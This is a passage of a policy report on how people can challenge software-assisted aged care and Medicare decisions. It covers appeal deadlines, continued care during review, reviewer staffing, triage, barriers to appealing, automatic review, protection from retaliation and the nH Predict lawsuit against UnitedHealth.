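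Nicole Fallon of LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged care providers, told McKnight's that Medicare Advantage members are often reluctant to appeal because of the financial consequences. Members who do appeal have quite a good chance of winning. American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026) cites figures from Acentra, one of the organisations that decide these appeals. Medicare Advantage patients brought 93% of the nursing home discharge appeals Acentra received, and Acentra sided with the patient in 48% of those cases.

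The rationale for Medicare's approach is that it pays for limited episodes of treatment, and if cover always continued until the decision, every appeal would extend it, whatever its merits. Goldberg does not bind private insurers, because the constitutional right to due process restrains governments. Federal rules do require most private health plans to keep covering an ongoing course of treatment during an internal appeal, but these plans seldom pay for long-term home care.

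Even so, Medicare allows care to continue in some cases. If a Medicare Advantage insurer authorised a hospital stay and the patient appeals in time against her discharge, the insurer keeps paying until noon on the day after the decision. Certain plans that combine Medicare and Medicaid must continue services during their internal review if the member asks within ten days of the notice or before the services are cut, whichever is later. According to CustomsMobile, these plans may not recover the cost of services provided during that review, although state rules on repayment apply if the member then takes a Medicaid dispute to a state hearing.

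But these combined plans need only continue services while the original authorisation lasts. A plan that authorises home care for three months at a time, and reassesses at the end of each period, could argue that the authorisation has expired and it has no services to continue.

### Ten weeks in the invented case

Suppose the agency takes the full 90 days to decide the woman's review, and another two weeks to put the result into effect. The reviewer again finds that she needs 26¾ hours a week. The table shows the total hours by which her care has fallen short of that level, or exceeded it, since 6 April.

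| Date | Event | Without continued care | With continued care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | She asks for a review by phone | 28 hours a week | 28 hours a week |
| 31 March | The agency acknowledges her request | 28 hours a week | 28 hours a week |
| 6 April | The cut is due | Falls to 18 hours a week | Stays at 28 hours a week |
| 20 April | Her file is still in the queue | 17½ hours short | 2½ hours over |
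| 18 May | The reviewer visits her | 52½ hours short | 7½ hours over |
| 15 June | The reviewer sets 26¾ hours | 87½ hours short | 12½ hours over |
| 29 June | The new hours begin | 105 hours short | 15 hours over |

Her care worker recorded that she needed help getting out of bed on 9 out of 14 mornings. At that rate, she would need help on about 45 of the 70 mornings between the cut and the decision, but no care worker would come. Backdated payments could at most refund what she had spent on private help.

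A shorter deadline reduces this harm but doesn't remove it. If the agency had to decide within 30 days, it would finish on 16 April, and she would have lost 12½ hours of care by then. If her current hours continued during the review, she would lose none, even if it took 90 days.

Continued care also changes what delay costs the agency. If her ten hours of care are cut while her file waits, the agency saves $300 a week at the invented price. Even if nobody delays her case deliberately, a manager who is short of staff will tend to neglect work whose delay costs the budget nothing. If her care continues and the cut was right, each week of delay costs the agency $300, which gives it a good reason to hire another reviewer.

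If the reviewer had instead upheld the 18 hours on 15 June, the agency would have provided 100 hours that it did not owe. In a programme with a fixed budget, those hours may come out of somebody else's care. But the agency can budget for such losses across thousands of people, while the woman has no way to spread out 87½ missing hours.

Continuing care during a review does not help people who have no care to continue. An older Australian assessed for the first time has no earlier level of care to keep, and a patient refused rehabilitation after a stroke has not started it, so both depend entirely on the review deadline.

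### When the agency misses the deadline

When a reviewer misses the deadline, the law can treat the silence as approval, pass the case to someone else, leave the person to complain or even treat the silence as a refusal. In Australia, if the reviewer has not given notice of a decision within 90 days, the law treats the original decision as affirmed, which gives the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing the same result as rejecting the request. The department must warn the person of this when it acknowledges her request. She can then go to the tribunal without waiting any longer, but she has to pay a fee and has no reasons from the reviewer to respond to.

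Medicare Advantage also treats a missed deadline as a refusal, but the insurer must then send the file to the independent reviewer, so the patient does not have to do anything. If a private Medicaid plan misses its deadline, the member may go straight to a state hearing, according to eCFR's *General requirements*, but she must know this and request the hearing. When a state hearing runs late, the agency has to document why, but this does little to help a member who is still waiting for a decision.

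Deemed approval, under which the person wins the review if the agency misses the deadline, would give agencies the strongest incentive to decide on time. None of the routes in the table includes it. It would sometimes award unnecessary or unsafe care. It could also lead reviewers with many cases due to uphold cuts hastily, just before the deadline, to avoid automatic approvals.

For someone who already receives care, automatic escalation with continued care seems better. The woman would keep her 28 hours, an outside reviewer would receive the file the day after the deadline, and the agency could not recover the cost of care after that date. Medicare's fast appeals already put some of the cost of a delay on the party that causes it. An insurer that sends its records late must pay for the extra cover the delay requires.

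### How many reviewers it takes

An agency can meet a deadline only if it has enough reviewers. Suppose it receives 60 requests a week and each takes three hours to review, slightly longer than the woman's did. It needs 180 hours of review a week, which is exactly what six reviewers can supply if each has 30 hours left after meetings, training and leave.

The queue will grow if reviewers have only enough capacity for the average number of requests. For example, if they can review 60 cases a week and receive 55 requests one week and 65 the next, they run out of work in the first week and leave five cases unfinished in the second. They cannot save the idle hours for later, and with no spare capacity they have no dependable way to catch up.

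A simple formula from queueing theory gives the average time from request to decision:

*T* = 1 / (*c* − *r*)

Here *c* is the number of cases the team can finish in a week, *r* is the number that arrive, and *T* is in weeks. The formula treats the team as a single desk, and assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. It leaves out time spent waiting for records or for an appointment, so real reviews take longer. With 60 requests a week, it gives these results:

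| Cases the team can finish in a week | Spare capacity | Average time, in working days |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (seven reviewers) | 10 | ½ |
| 65 | 5 | 1 |
| 62 | 2 | 2½ |
| 61 | 1 | 5 |
| 60 (six reviewers) | 0 | Grows without limit |

Cutting capacity from 70 to 65 adds half a day to the average wait, while cutting it from 62 to 61 adds two and a half days. The second cut doubles the average wait, but a manager who looks only at how busy the reviewers are will see just a small rise, from 97% to 98%. Under the same assumptions, about one case in 20 takes more than three times the average.

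The seventh reviewer therefore makes a much bigger difference than a seventh of the work would suggest, but even seven reviewers cannot keep up with a surge in requests. Suppose the agency introduces new software and requests double to 120 a week for four weeks. The team finishes 70 a week, so the backlog grows by 50 a week and reaches 200. Someone who requests a review at that point waits almost three weeks for a reviewer to reach her file. When requests return to 60 a week, the team can reduce the backlog by only ten cases a week, so clearing it takes 20 weeks.

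Surges can be far larger. Australian requests rose at least tenfold after the aged care tool arrived. Here, a tenfold rise would mean 600 requests a week and require 60 reviewers, before allowing for any slack. But an agency chooses when to switch on new software, so it can train temporary reviewers beforehand or introduce the software one district at a time to spread out the requests.

### The case for and against short deadlines

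The argument for a short deadline is that harm starts on the first day without help. This argument is weaker for people who keep their existing hours of care during the review, but it still applies in full to people who had no hours before the decision.

The case against deadlines is that a reviewer in a hurry has to leave something out. During the surge, seven reviewers with 210 hours between them would have 1 hour 45 minutes for each of the 120 requests if they tried to keep up. The woman's review took 2 hours 40 minutes, half of it for the home visit. Reviewers would probably cut the visit first and then depend more on the papers the software had used. Agreeing with the software is also quicker than working out a different number, so time pressure favours approval.

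Medicare's fast appeals suggest that reviewers can work quickly without routinely approving the insurer's decision. Acentra has some of the shortest deadlines in the table, yet it sided with nearly half of the Medicare Advantage patients. That figure covers only patients who chose to appeal, and it doesn't show whether each decision was right. It probably helps that the reviewer is independent of the insurer and that the insurer has to prove that ending cover is correct. If the insurer's records are missing, the reviewer may decide without them, so a rushed reviewer has no particular reason to favour the insurer.

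A short deadline can also leave the patient too little time to find evidence. In the second stage of the fast appeal in traditional Medicare, she may ask for up to 14 more days. Agencies should offer this more widely, as long as care continues in the meantime. Otherwise she may have to give up as much as two weeks of help to get a letter from her doctor.

### Sorting requests by urgency

Triage eases the conflict by applying the short deadline only to people who cannot wait. A Medicare Advantage insurer must expedite a review if the standard time could seriously jeopardise the patient's life, health or ability to regain maximum function. The insurer must accept a physician's statement that it could. States must also run an expedited process for Medicaid hearings, according to eCFR's *Expedited appeals*.

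In the staffing example, suppose one request in five is urgent. Even at the height of the surge, only 24 urgent requests arrive each week, and a team that can finish 70 a week could handle them within days. The other 96 people then share the remaining 46 places, so they wait longer than they would without triage. This is the right choice if their cases can wait, but triage doesn't add hours of review. If the agency labelled 80 of the 120 requests urgent, even the urgent queue would grow.

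Relying on the physician's word also favours patients whose physician is willing to contact the insurer. A patient who asks on her own must persuade the insurer to expedite the review, and it may refuse and apply the 30-day limit. She can then file an expedited grievance, which the insurer must answer within 24 hours, but this adds another procedure when she is already ill.

The serious-jeopardy test suits sudden medical danger better than slow decline. Missing one breakfast does not put a woman in serious jeopardy, but missing breakfast for six weeks may. Agencies should therefore set a maximum wait for every case and move a request up the queue if the person's condition gets worse.

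Staff can misjudge how urgent a request is if they rely on the record that the person disputes. The woman's file wrongly records that she gets up alone, so her request looks routine. The agency can avoid this by asking her, when she phones, what will happen on the first morning that nobody comes. It can also keep her care hours in place during the review, so that it can reserve its fastest reviews for people who have no care to continue.

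## Why few people ask for a review and who can ask for them

These deadlines start only when somebody asks for a review, and few people do. The fullest figures come from Medicare Advantage, whose insurers must tell the federal government how often they refuse prior authorisation. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by an American health policy research organisation, counts 52.8 million decisions in 2024. Insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%). Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

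The figures do not show how many refusals involved software. A bill in Congress would make insurers report how many requests they approve or refuse with technology such as AI, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

### The refusals nobody contests

An appeal rate of 11.5% means about 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded. Nobody contested the other 3.6 million or so refusals. If appeals against those had succeeded at the same rate, insurers would have reversed another 2.9 million refusals.

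That number is certainly too high, partly because patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Some appeals succeed only because they supply a document that was missing from the first request. A doctor can often fix that by sending a new request instead, and the patient then gets the care even though the refusal still counts as uncontested. More than a quarter of refusals are also partial, and a patient who asked for 14 therapy sessions and got 10 may be content with that.

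It is harder to judge how much too high it is. The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet the success rate stayed above 80%. If the extra appeals had been much weaker than the earlier ones, the success rate should have dropped, although insurers also changed their practices in those years. In traditional Medicare, however, the success rate was higher for a service where appeals were rarer. In 2022 people appealed only 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment and supplies, and 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. They appealed 19.6% of refusals for non-emergency ambulance journeys, and 26.3% of those appeals succeeded. These services are very different, so the comparison only hints that people who seldom appeal pick their best cases.

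Even if unappealed refusals were only a quarter as likely to be reversed as appealed ones, insurers would have reversed about 730,000 more refusals in 2024 had people appealed them all. The same calculation isn't possible for 2025, because insurers were required to publish percentages but not counts. KFF found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests that year and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed.

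### What stops people from asking

Many people do not know there is anything to contest. Yang complains in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists that patients, and often their clinicians, cannot tell whether a human took a meaningful part in a decision. If the notice in the invented case had mentioned only a nurse, the woman might have assumed that the nurse had worked out the 18 hours herself, and so deferred to her.

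Others do not know that they have a right to object. The Commonwealth Fund (2024), an American health research foundation, asked insured adults under 65 why they had not challenged a medical bill they thought their insurer should have covered. Of these, 54% were not sure they had the right, and a quarter did not know whom to contact. A bill is easier to understand than an algorithm's estimate of someone's needs, so both figures may well be higher for care decisions.

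Illness, dementia and poor eyesight can make the notice useless. The *Review of My Aged Care* (2025), by Australia's Inspector-General of Aged Care, examined the website and phone service through which everyone must apply for aged care. It cites advocates who knew of legally blind people being sent their assessment results in detailed letters they could not read. Staff expected people with hearing loss to deal with them by phone. The contact centre also calls from a private number, which many older people will not answer because they fear a scam.

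Someone who needed help to apply will probably need at least as much help to argue that the assessment was wrong, though the Inspector-General studied how people get into the system, not how they challenge its results. One visitor to the website, whose mother had undiagnosed dementia, found little there for people who cannot make their own decisions.

Almost 6% of Australians over 65 speak English poorly or not at all. Care finders, who help vulnerable people apply, told the Inspector-General that staff use interpreters too little and that some people fall back on guesswork and body language. This can distort the assessment and also prevent the person from challenging it. For example, a woman may nod at a question about getting out of bed because she hasn't understood it. She may then get too few hours of care and be unable to read the letter explaining how to object, because it is in English.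 A relative can translate, but she may not want to talk about her incontinence in front of her son.

Asking for a review can also cost money. The Australian tribunal charges a fee, and even where the review is free, a Medicaid recipient who keeps her care during a hearing may have to repay the cost of that care if she loses. In focus groups for the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, some patients said that while they waited for the insurer's answer, their hospital or doctor had threatened to send their unpaid bills to debt collectors. A man in his thirties simply paid for his laboratory tests because he was afraid of damaging his credit record.

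Relatives often make the request, and many are already exhausted. A man whose wife had cancer told the same researchers that he had asked eight people the same question and received eight different answers. The Australian government offers face-to-face help at some service centres, but the staff do not visit people at home. One woman could not use this help because she could not leave her sick husband. She could have tried a video call, but only about 2% of appointments were by video in 2023–24.

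The last barrier is the belief that nothing will change. Many people in the Commonwealth Fund survey who had not appealed gave this reason. Their doubt was reasonable, since only 30% of those who did challenge a refusal of prior authorisation got the care their doctor had recommended, and another quarter got something different. But these were privately insured adults under 65. A Medicare Advantage member who gives up for the same reason is probably underestimating her chances, and her insurer could correct that by printing the success rate of appeals on the refusal. Some people also fear how the care provider will react if they complain, and in Australia more than a third of the requests that officials had finalised ended in withdrawal.

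### Who may ask for someone else

A representative can get round most of these barriers, but each kind of representative needs some form of authority. The American rules are the most detailed:

| Who asks | What they need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Relative or friend | For Medicare, a form that both they and the patient sign | The patient must still understand what she is signing |
| Guardian, or holder of a power of attorney | A court order, or a document the person signed earlier, that covers this kind of decision | A court may take longer than the deadline for asking |
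| Treating doctor | In Medicare Advantage, only to notify the patient, if she has not yet had the care; in a private Medicaid plan, her written consent | Cannot ask a Medicaid plan to continue her care during the appeal |
| Care worker | The same form as a relative | Their employer may have made the decision |
| Long-term care ombudsman | The resident's consent, or her representative's; if she cannot consent and has no representative, neither | Works mainly in care homes, and must first hear of the problem |
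| Advocate or lawyer | Her authority to act, and usually public funding | Too few of them |

The ombudsman in the table is an advocate whom every US state must provide free of charge to care home residents. The role is quite different from that of Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman.

Doctors are probably the most effective of these representatives, because they have the medical records and staff who deal with insurers every day. They also have a financial reason to appeal, since they cannot bill for a refused treatment. One patient in the focus groups planned to ask their physiotherapist to resubmit the request and "make a better case for me". An older woman who loses help with washing has no equivalent representative, because her doctor did not prescribe the hours of help and may not hear that they have stopped.

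In Australia, the new Aged Care Act created registered supporters, who can receive information and help an older person make and communicate decisions. The role does not let them decide for the older person. The Inspector-General of Aged Care recommended more staff training on how much authority each kind of representative has. She also heard that well-meaning representatives sometimes act without fully telling the older person what is happening. A reviewer should therefore speak to the older person wherever possible, even if someone else made the request.

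### The demand for advocates

People without a willing relative may have to rely on a professional. The Australian government funds the Older Persons Advocacy Network (OPAN), whose nine member organisations help older people and their representatives free of charge (OPAN, 2025). OPAN's *The National Aged Care Advocacy Program Presenting Issues* (2026) counts 32,025 instances of advocacy and information in the first half of 2025–26, about 23% more than half the previous year's total of 52,206. That total was 18% higher than the year before, while the number of people in aged care grew by only 3.28% (OPAN press release, 2025).

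The assessment tool can explain little of the latest increase, because it was in use for only the last two of those six months. The count also includes people who only wanted information. But the advocates were already busier before requests for review multiplied.

The Inspector-General found that the other sources of help were also hard to reach. The Royal Commission into aged care had wanted care finders for every older person who needed one, but the government limited them to vulnerable people who need intensive support. Of the clients in the care finder programme's first year, 87% found it easy to use, but the department did not promote it nationally, to avoid requests from people who did not qualify. This is understandable when places are scarce, but someone who does qualify may never hear of the programme, and people with dementia and no family are the least likely to find it by themselves.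 The Inspector-General concluded that whether people succeeded in getting care depended largely on factors beyond their control.

In the United States, consumer assistance programmes help people dispute insurers' decisions. According to the Commonwealth Fund, they still operate in 31 states and the District of Columbia, although their federal funding has ended. Connecticut's programme recovered $4.3 million for patients in 2021.

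### A person with dementia and nobody to ask

Suppose an 87-year-old man with advanced dementia lives alone and has no relatives. A public agency pays a care provider a fixed monthly sum to look after him, and the provider decides how many visits he needs. Its software recommends two a day instead of four, and a manager agrees. The provider saves wages on each visit it drops. The decision notice is sent to the man, who puts it in a drawer.

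He cannot validly appoint a representative, and he never signed a power of attorney. His doctor sees him every few months and relies on the provider for news of him. A court could appoint a public guardian, but someone would have to apply, and the deadline would probably pass first. The care workers know that he has stopped eating lunch, but they work for the company that made the decision.

The provider would have had a strong reason to help him challenge the cut if the cut had reduced its income. Because it gains instead, he has lost the ally most likely to notice that something is wrong. For the same reason, the provider must not be allowed to act as his representative or to tell the agency that he accepts the result.

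In England, the Care Act 2014 partly addresses this problem by requiring councils to arrange an independent advocate for anyone who would have substantial difficulty taking part in their own assessment and has no suitable person to support them. A paid carer does not count as suitable. An agency could apply the same principle to reviews by sending a copy of the notice to an advocate whenever its file shows that a person probably has dementia and has no representative. The time limit for requesting a review would start when the advocate received the copy, and the advocate could then visit the person and request one.

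An advocate who has never met the man cannot know what he would have wanted, but she can find out whether he is losing weight or missing his tablets. Either would be enough to show that somebody should look at the decision again. If no advocate is free for two months, the agency needs a way to review the decision without a request.

### Automatic review

Under automatic review, the agency sends certain decisions to a reviewer whether or not anyone objects. Three groups have the strongest claim to this: people whose care is cut by a large amount, such as a quarter; people whose cover ends; and people who receive an adverse decision, cannot contest it themselves and have no representative. The agency should add up cuts over a year, or it could avoid reviews in the first group by making two cuts of 20%. The third group should include first-time applicants, who have no existing care to lose.

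The main argument for automatic review is fairness. A right that people must claim mostly helps those who can read the notice, get a letter from a doctor and spend an afternoon on the phone, or who have someone to do it for them. The people with the least support may also have the least accurate assessments, because nobody was there to correct a wrong answer. Few of them will ask for a review, so an agency that looks only at requests may conclude that they are satisfied.

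There is some evidence that automatic review also makes organisations more careful. Medicare Advantage insurers must send refusals they uphold on appeal to an independent reviewer, but private Medicaid plans and the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act have no such rule. In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals, against 47% in Medicaid plans and 43% in the marketplaces. According to KFF, the US health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers examine their own refusals more carefully when they know an outsider will see them. The three groups of patients differ in age, health and the treatments they need, so the rule may explain only part of the gap. The rule also helps only people who have already appealed once.

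The most serious objection to automatic review is that it leaves reviewers too little time for each case. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, of which 1,000 fall into the three groups. Each full review takes three hours, and each reviewer has 1,380 hours a year for reviews. When review is not automatic, 1.2% of people ask for one, as in Australia.

| Approach | Full reviews a year | Hours | Reviewers needed |
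|---|---|---|---|
| On request only | 120 | 360 | 0.3 |
| Automatic for the three groups, on request for everyone else | 1,108 | 3,324 | 2.4 |
| Automatic for every decision | 10,000 | 30,000 | 21.7 |

Reviewing everything would be wasteful, since many of the 10,000 decisions give people what they asked for. Even the middle option needs about nine times as many hours as review on request. If the agency hired no extra reviewers, each would have about 20 minutes per case, and the woman who phoned with good evidence would get a worse review because reviewers would also have to cover a thousand people who had not asked for one. Australia already has a long queue for assessments and could hardly move assessors to this work without lengthening that queue.

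A short first look would reduce the reviewers' workload. A reviewer could spend half an hour on each of the 1,000 automatic cases, checking the answers against the care worker's log and phoning the person or someone who knows them. If a third of these cases raised a doubt and went on to a full review, the total would fall to roughly 1,820 hours, or the work of 1.3 reviewers. There is a risk that reviewers will pass cases at the first look without properly checking them. The agency can test for this by fully reviewing a random sample of the cases that passed.

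Some people will not want an automatic review. A man who is glad to have fewer strangers in his house may resent another visit, and others will worry that the reviewer will cut their care further. The agency should let anyone who understands the choice decline, and an automatic review should not leave anyone with less care than the decision under review. If the agency can afford automatic reviews for only one of the three groups, it should choose the people who cannot ask and have nobody to ask for them, because the other two groups can still request a review by phone. The woman in the invented case lost 36% of her hours, so with a 25% threshold a reviewer would have opened her file even if she had never phoned.

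## Protecting people who ask and staff who disagree from retaliation

Unlike an automatic review, a requested one gives the care provider someone to blame. The woman in the invented case phones the agency on 17 March, and the next morning its care worker comes to help her wash. If the worker's manager resents the call, the worker may start arriving later or leaving sooner, while the woman's 28 hours stay the same on paper.

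Retaliation means treating a person receiving care, a relative or a member of staff worse in any way because they asked for a review or disagreed with the software.

### Small acts with ordinary explanations

In a care home, retaliation might be slower answers to the call bell, a move to a room far from friends, stricter visiting hours for an outspoken daughter or, at worst, a discharge notice. All of these also happen for ordinary reasons, as when a nurse answers a bell late because another resident has fallen. A resident can often show what happened to her, but to prove retaliation she must also show the reason, which only the staff know.

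People can be too afraid of retaliation to complain, even in a home where it has never happened. This fear is hard to measure because a resident who is afraid to complain may be just as afraid to admit it to an interviewer. American long-term care ombudsmen record retaliation as a separate category of complaint, but they don't hear from people who are too afraid to come forward. A home may therefore have no complaints because it is very good or because people there are afraid.

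Insurers' decisions can raise the same suspicion. Dale Tetzloff, a 74-year-old man recovering from a stroke, lost his cover after 20 days in a nursing home, according to a lawsuit described in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023). His wife appealed and won, but after 40 days the insurer refused cover again. A family in that position cannot tell whether the second refusal is punishment for the appeal or the result of a routine check. In a July 2026 letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), two senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients receive another termination notice after a successful appeal, and how soon. Those figures could show a pattern without proof of a motive.

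### What existing law already covers

Residents of American nursing homes have the clearest protection. Federal regulations (42 CFR 483.10) let them voice grievances "without discrimination or reprisal", including grievances about care they have not received, and let them do so anonymously. The regulations also forbid reprisals against residents for using their other rights. Neither rule depends on how the home made its decision, so both would cover a resident who asks for a review of a software recommendation.

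Enforcement is weaker. If a resident complains to the state, inspectors visit and the home may have to pay a fine, but the resident receives none of it. In Health and Hospital Corporation of Marion County v. Talevski (2023), the US Supreme Court let a resident's family sue a government-owned home over some federal rights, but most American nursing homes are private.

Federal law also limits the reasons for which a nursing home may discharge a resident. It normally requires 30 days' notice, and the resident can usually stay while she appeals. One permitted reason is that the home can no longer meet her needs, so a successful review could put her at risk of discharge. If the reviewer agrees with her that the software underestimated her needs, the home may say it can't provide that much care. The home should therefore have to show what extra care it tried to arrange before it uses the review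 as grounds for discharge.

Protection is less consistent outside nursing homes. Washington State allows all long-term care facilities to discharge residents on only four grounds, including non-payment and closure. But the Washington State Board of Health's *Health Impact Review of HB 1859* (2024) indicates that residents of assisted living and adult family homes lacked the discharge notice and appeal rights of nursing home residents. An adult family home usually looks after two to six people and doesn't need to have a nurse on site.

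The woman in the invented case lives in her own home. If that home were in the United States, federal rules would protect her from reprisal by a Medicare-certified home health agency. States must also ensure that private Medicaid plans do not treat members worse for using their rights. An agency that only helps with washing and meals may fall outside both rules.

Minnesota has gone further than most states. Its law forbids nursing homes and assisted living facilities from retaliating against a resident or employee over a good-faith complaint or the assertion of a right. It also covers people who act for the resident. *S.F. No. 1918*, a summary for the state senate (Heikel, 2025), describes a 2025 bill that would let residents sue for damages or a court order and would require all nursing home employees to take annual training on retaliation. The bill's retaliation sections do not cover home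 care.

A right to sue for damages has limited value for someone whose bell goes unanswered, because the damages would be small and she might not live to see the trial, so a quick court order would help her more.

The Statement of Rights in Australia's Aged Care Act 2024 includes a right to complain without fear of reprisal, but nobody can enforce the Statement directly in court. The Act's whistleblower provisions carry penalties and allow anonymous reports, but they protect only people who report a suspected breach of the Act. An older person who says the assessment tool gave her too low a level is usually alleging a mistake rather than a breach.

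| Protection | Does it cover a request for review of an AI-assisted decision? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| US nursing home rules on reprisal | Yes, as a grievance or the use of a right | State inspectors |
| US limits on nursing home discharge | Only if the home responds with a discharge | State hearing officials |
| US rule for private Medicaid plans | Yes, but only against worse treatment by the plan | The state |
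| Minnesota's retaliation law | Yes, in nursing homes and assisted living | The state health commissioner; also the courts, under the 2025 bill |
| Australia's Statement of Rights | Probably, as a complaint | The aged care regulator |
| Australia's whistleblower provisions | Only if the person also reports a suspected breach | The regulator and the courts |

### Pressure on staff: the nH Predict case

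Staff are often the first to notice that a recommendation is wrong, so it matters whether they can safely say so. The best-known dispute about this concerns nH Predict, which predicts how long a patient will stay in a nursing home.

The tool, nH Predict, belongs to naviHealth, which manages such stays for Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 and has since renamed it Optum Home & Community Care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. nH Predict compares a new patient with a database of about six million earlier patients.

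UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients through their stays and may approve more days but not refuse them. According to the company, only its medical directors, about 122 physicians, can refuse more days, and it maintains that they do so without relying on nH Predict.

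By the same account, coordinators use the prediction to help decide when to check whether a patient still qualifies for cover. At that check, they either approve more days or refer the case to a medical director. The prediction can therefore influence when a patient first risks losing her cover, even if no medical director looks at it. UnitedHealth adds that coordinators set the dates of these checks using their own clinical judgement.

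Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length its algorithm predicted, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). When employees argued that a patient needed to stay longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm.

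One patient, Walter, had a predicted stay of 16.6 days. Three percent of that is about 12 hours and 1% is about four, and nobody can judge an older person's recovery that precisely. If the target applied to the average across a coordinator's patients, the coordinator could give one patient an extra day only by taking a day from another.

Ross and Herman also found that two days before Walter was denied payment, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6 days in asserting that she no longer qualified. This is hard to reconcile with UnitedHealth's statement that medical directors do not rely on the tool. But it is a single case, and Walter's insurer was not UnitedHealth.

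There is less evidence about punishment. According to KFF Health News's summary, *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege*, STAT's later investigation found that the company pressured medical staff to end payments in line with the algorithm. The Hospitalist reports that the class action alleges the company disciplines employees who depart from the algorithm's predictions. No court has ruled on that allegation.

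*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-acute care (rehabilitation and nursing after a hospital stay) rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. In a 2021 test of one automated model, staff handled cases faster and refused more of them. According to the company's minutes, the extra refusals were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed.

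These figures concern requests to begin care, whereas the lawsuit is mainly about ending it. The report also left open whether software or human discretion caused the refusals. It warned that nurses and doctors "may face pressure to rubber-stamp" recommendations, and it asked CMS to make insurers guard against this. In their 2026 letter, the senators say the earlier investigation documented ways in which employees "may have been pressured". That is a reason for concern, but it is not a finding that the insurers punished anybody.

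The class action began in November 2023. Its lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. After UnitedHealthcare stopped paying, he and his family spent $12,000 to $14,000 a month on his care for almost a year, until he died. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because the insurer had promised in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

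In a case about AI coverage denials, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors. The court refused to order disclosure of every naviHealth employee's disciplinary file, and it postponed deciding whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the company must also name the coordinators and medical directors involved in refusals for 300 patients.

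A ruling on these questions is still some way off. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class, and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip, because on 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence and asked both sides to propose later deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). The defence relies on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The doctrine matters here because the plaintiffs want compensation for premiums they say they overpaid (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

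The plaintiffs are patients, and their surviving claims concern what their insurance documents promised them. Even if they won on every claim, a coordinator would not get her job back. An employee who lost pay for approving an extra week would have to bring her own claim.

### Laws and contracts that protect clinical judgement

Some state laws, such as California's and Utah's, require a clinician's own decision or judgement, and they put that duty on the insurer and its reviewers. A reviewer whose employer punishes her for using her own judgement will often have to rely on general employment law for protection.

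Federal rules protect some clinicians who take the patient's side. A Medicare Advantage insurer may not punish a physician for supporting a patient's request for a fast decision, and a private Medicaid plan may not punish a provider who supports a member's appeal. These rules were written for treating doctors and offer little protection to a coordinator employed by the insurer, who is under the most direct pressure to follow the software.

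Whistleblower laws can protect some staff who disagree with an AI-assisted decision. Minnesota's law protects employees who report in good faith that health care falls below a legal or recognised professional standard and may put the public at risk. It also protects employees who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal and tell the employer that this is why. A nurse would therefore do better to write "this discharge is unsafe because he cannot stand" than "I disagree with the program".

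In Texas, a nurse whose employer asks her to do something she believes would violate her duty to a patient can invoke "safe harbor" and have a committee of nurses review the request. The employer may not retaliate, and the nursing board may not discipline her over the disputed conduct if she used the procedure properly. The law predates current AI tools, but an instruction to follow an AI recommendation she believes is unsafe could qualify.

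Nurses' unions have also begun to bargain over AI. A contract can add something that most statutes lack, an arbitrator who can cancel a warning within months. A useful clause might read:

> A nurse may depart from a software recommendation if she records her clinical reason. The employer will not discipline her for the departure unless it shows that her reason was unsound. The employer will not use how often she agrees with the software to set her pay, shifts or performance rating.

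If the reports about naviHealth are right, the company did not need to forbid employees from departing from the algorithm's predictions, because its 1% target made each departure count against them. A law that bans only formal discipline would leave such a target in place.

Some nurses will depart from the software carelessly, or approve extra days to avoid an argument with a family, and employers fairly object that managers cannot correct these decisions if they are not allowed to review departures. But a high rate of departure is weak evidence of poor judgement, since a nurse may simply have sicker patients. The manager should read a sample of her cases, including some in which she agreed with the software, and judge the reasons she gave.

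### A home with one nurse per shift

Safeguards that work in a large organisation can fail in a small home. Suppose a home has 24 residents and one nurse on each shift. After a run of bed-sensor alerts, its software recommends that a resident not walk alone at night, and the manager adopts the restriction. The night nurse thinks the resident walks safely and tells his daughter. When the daughter asks for a review, she mentions that he is steady on his feet at 3 a.m., and the manager knows at once that the nurse told her.

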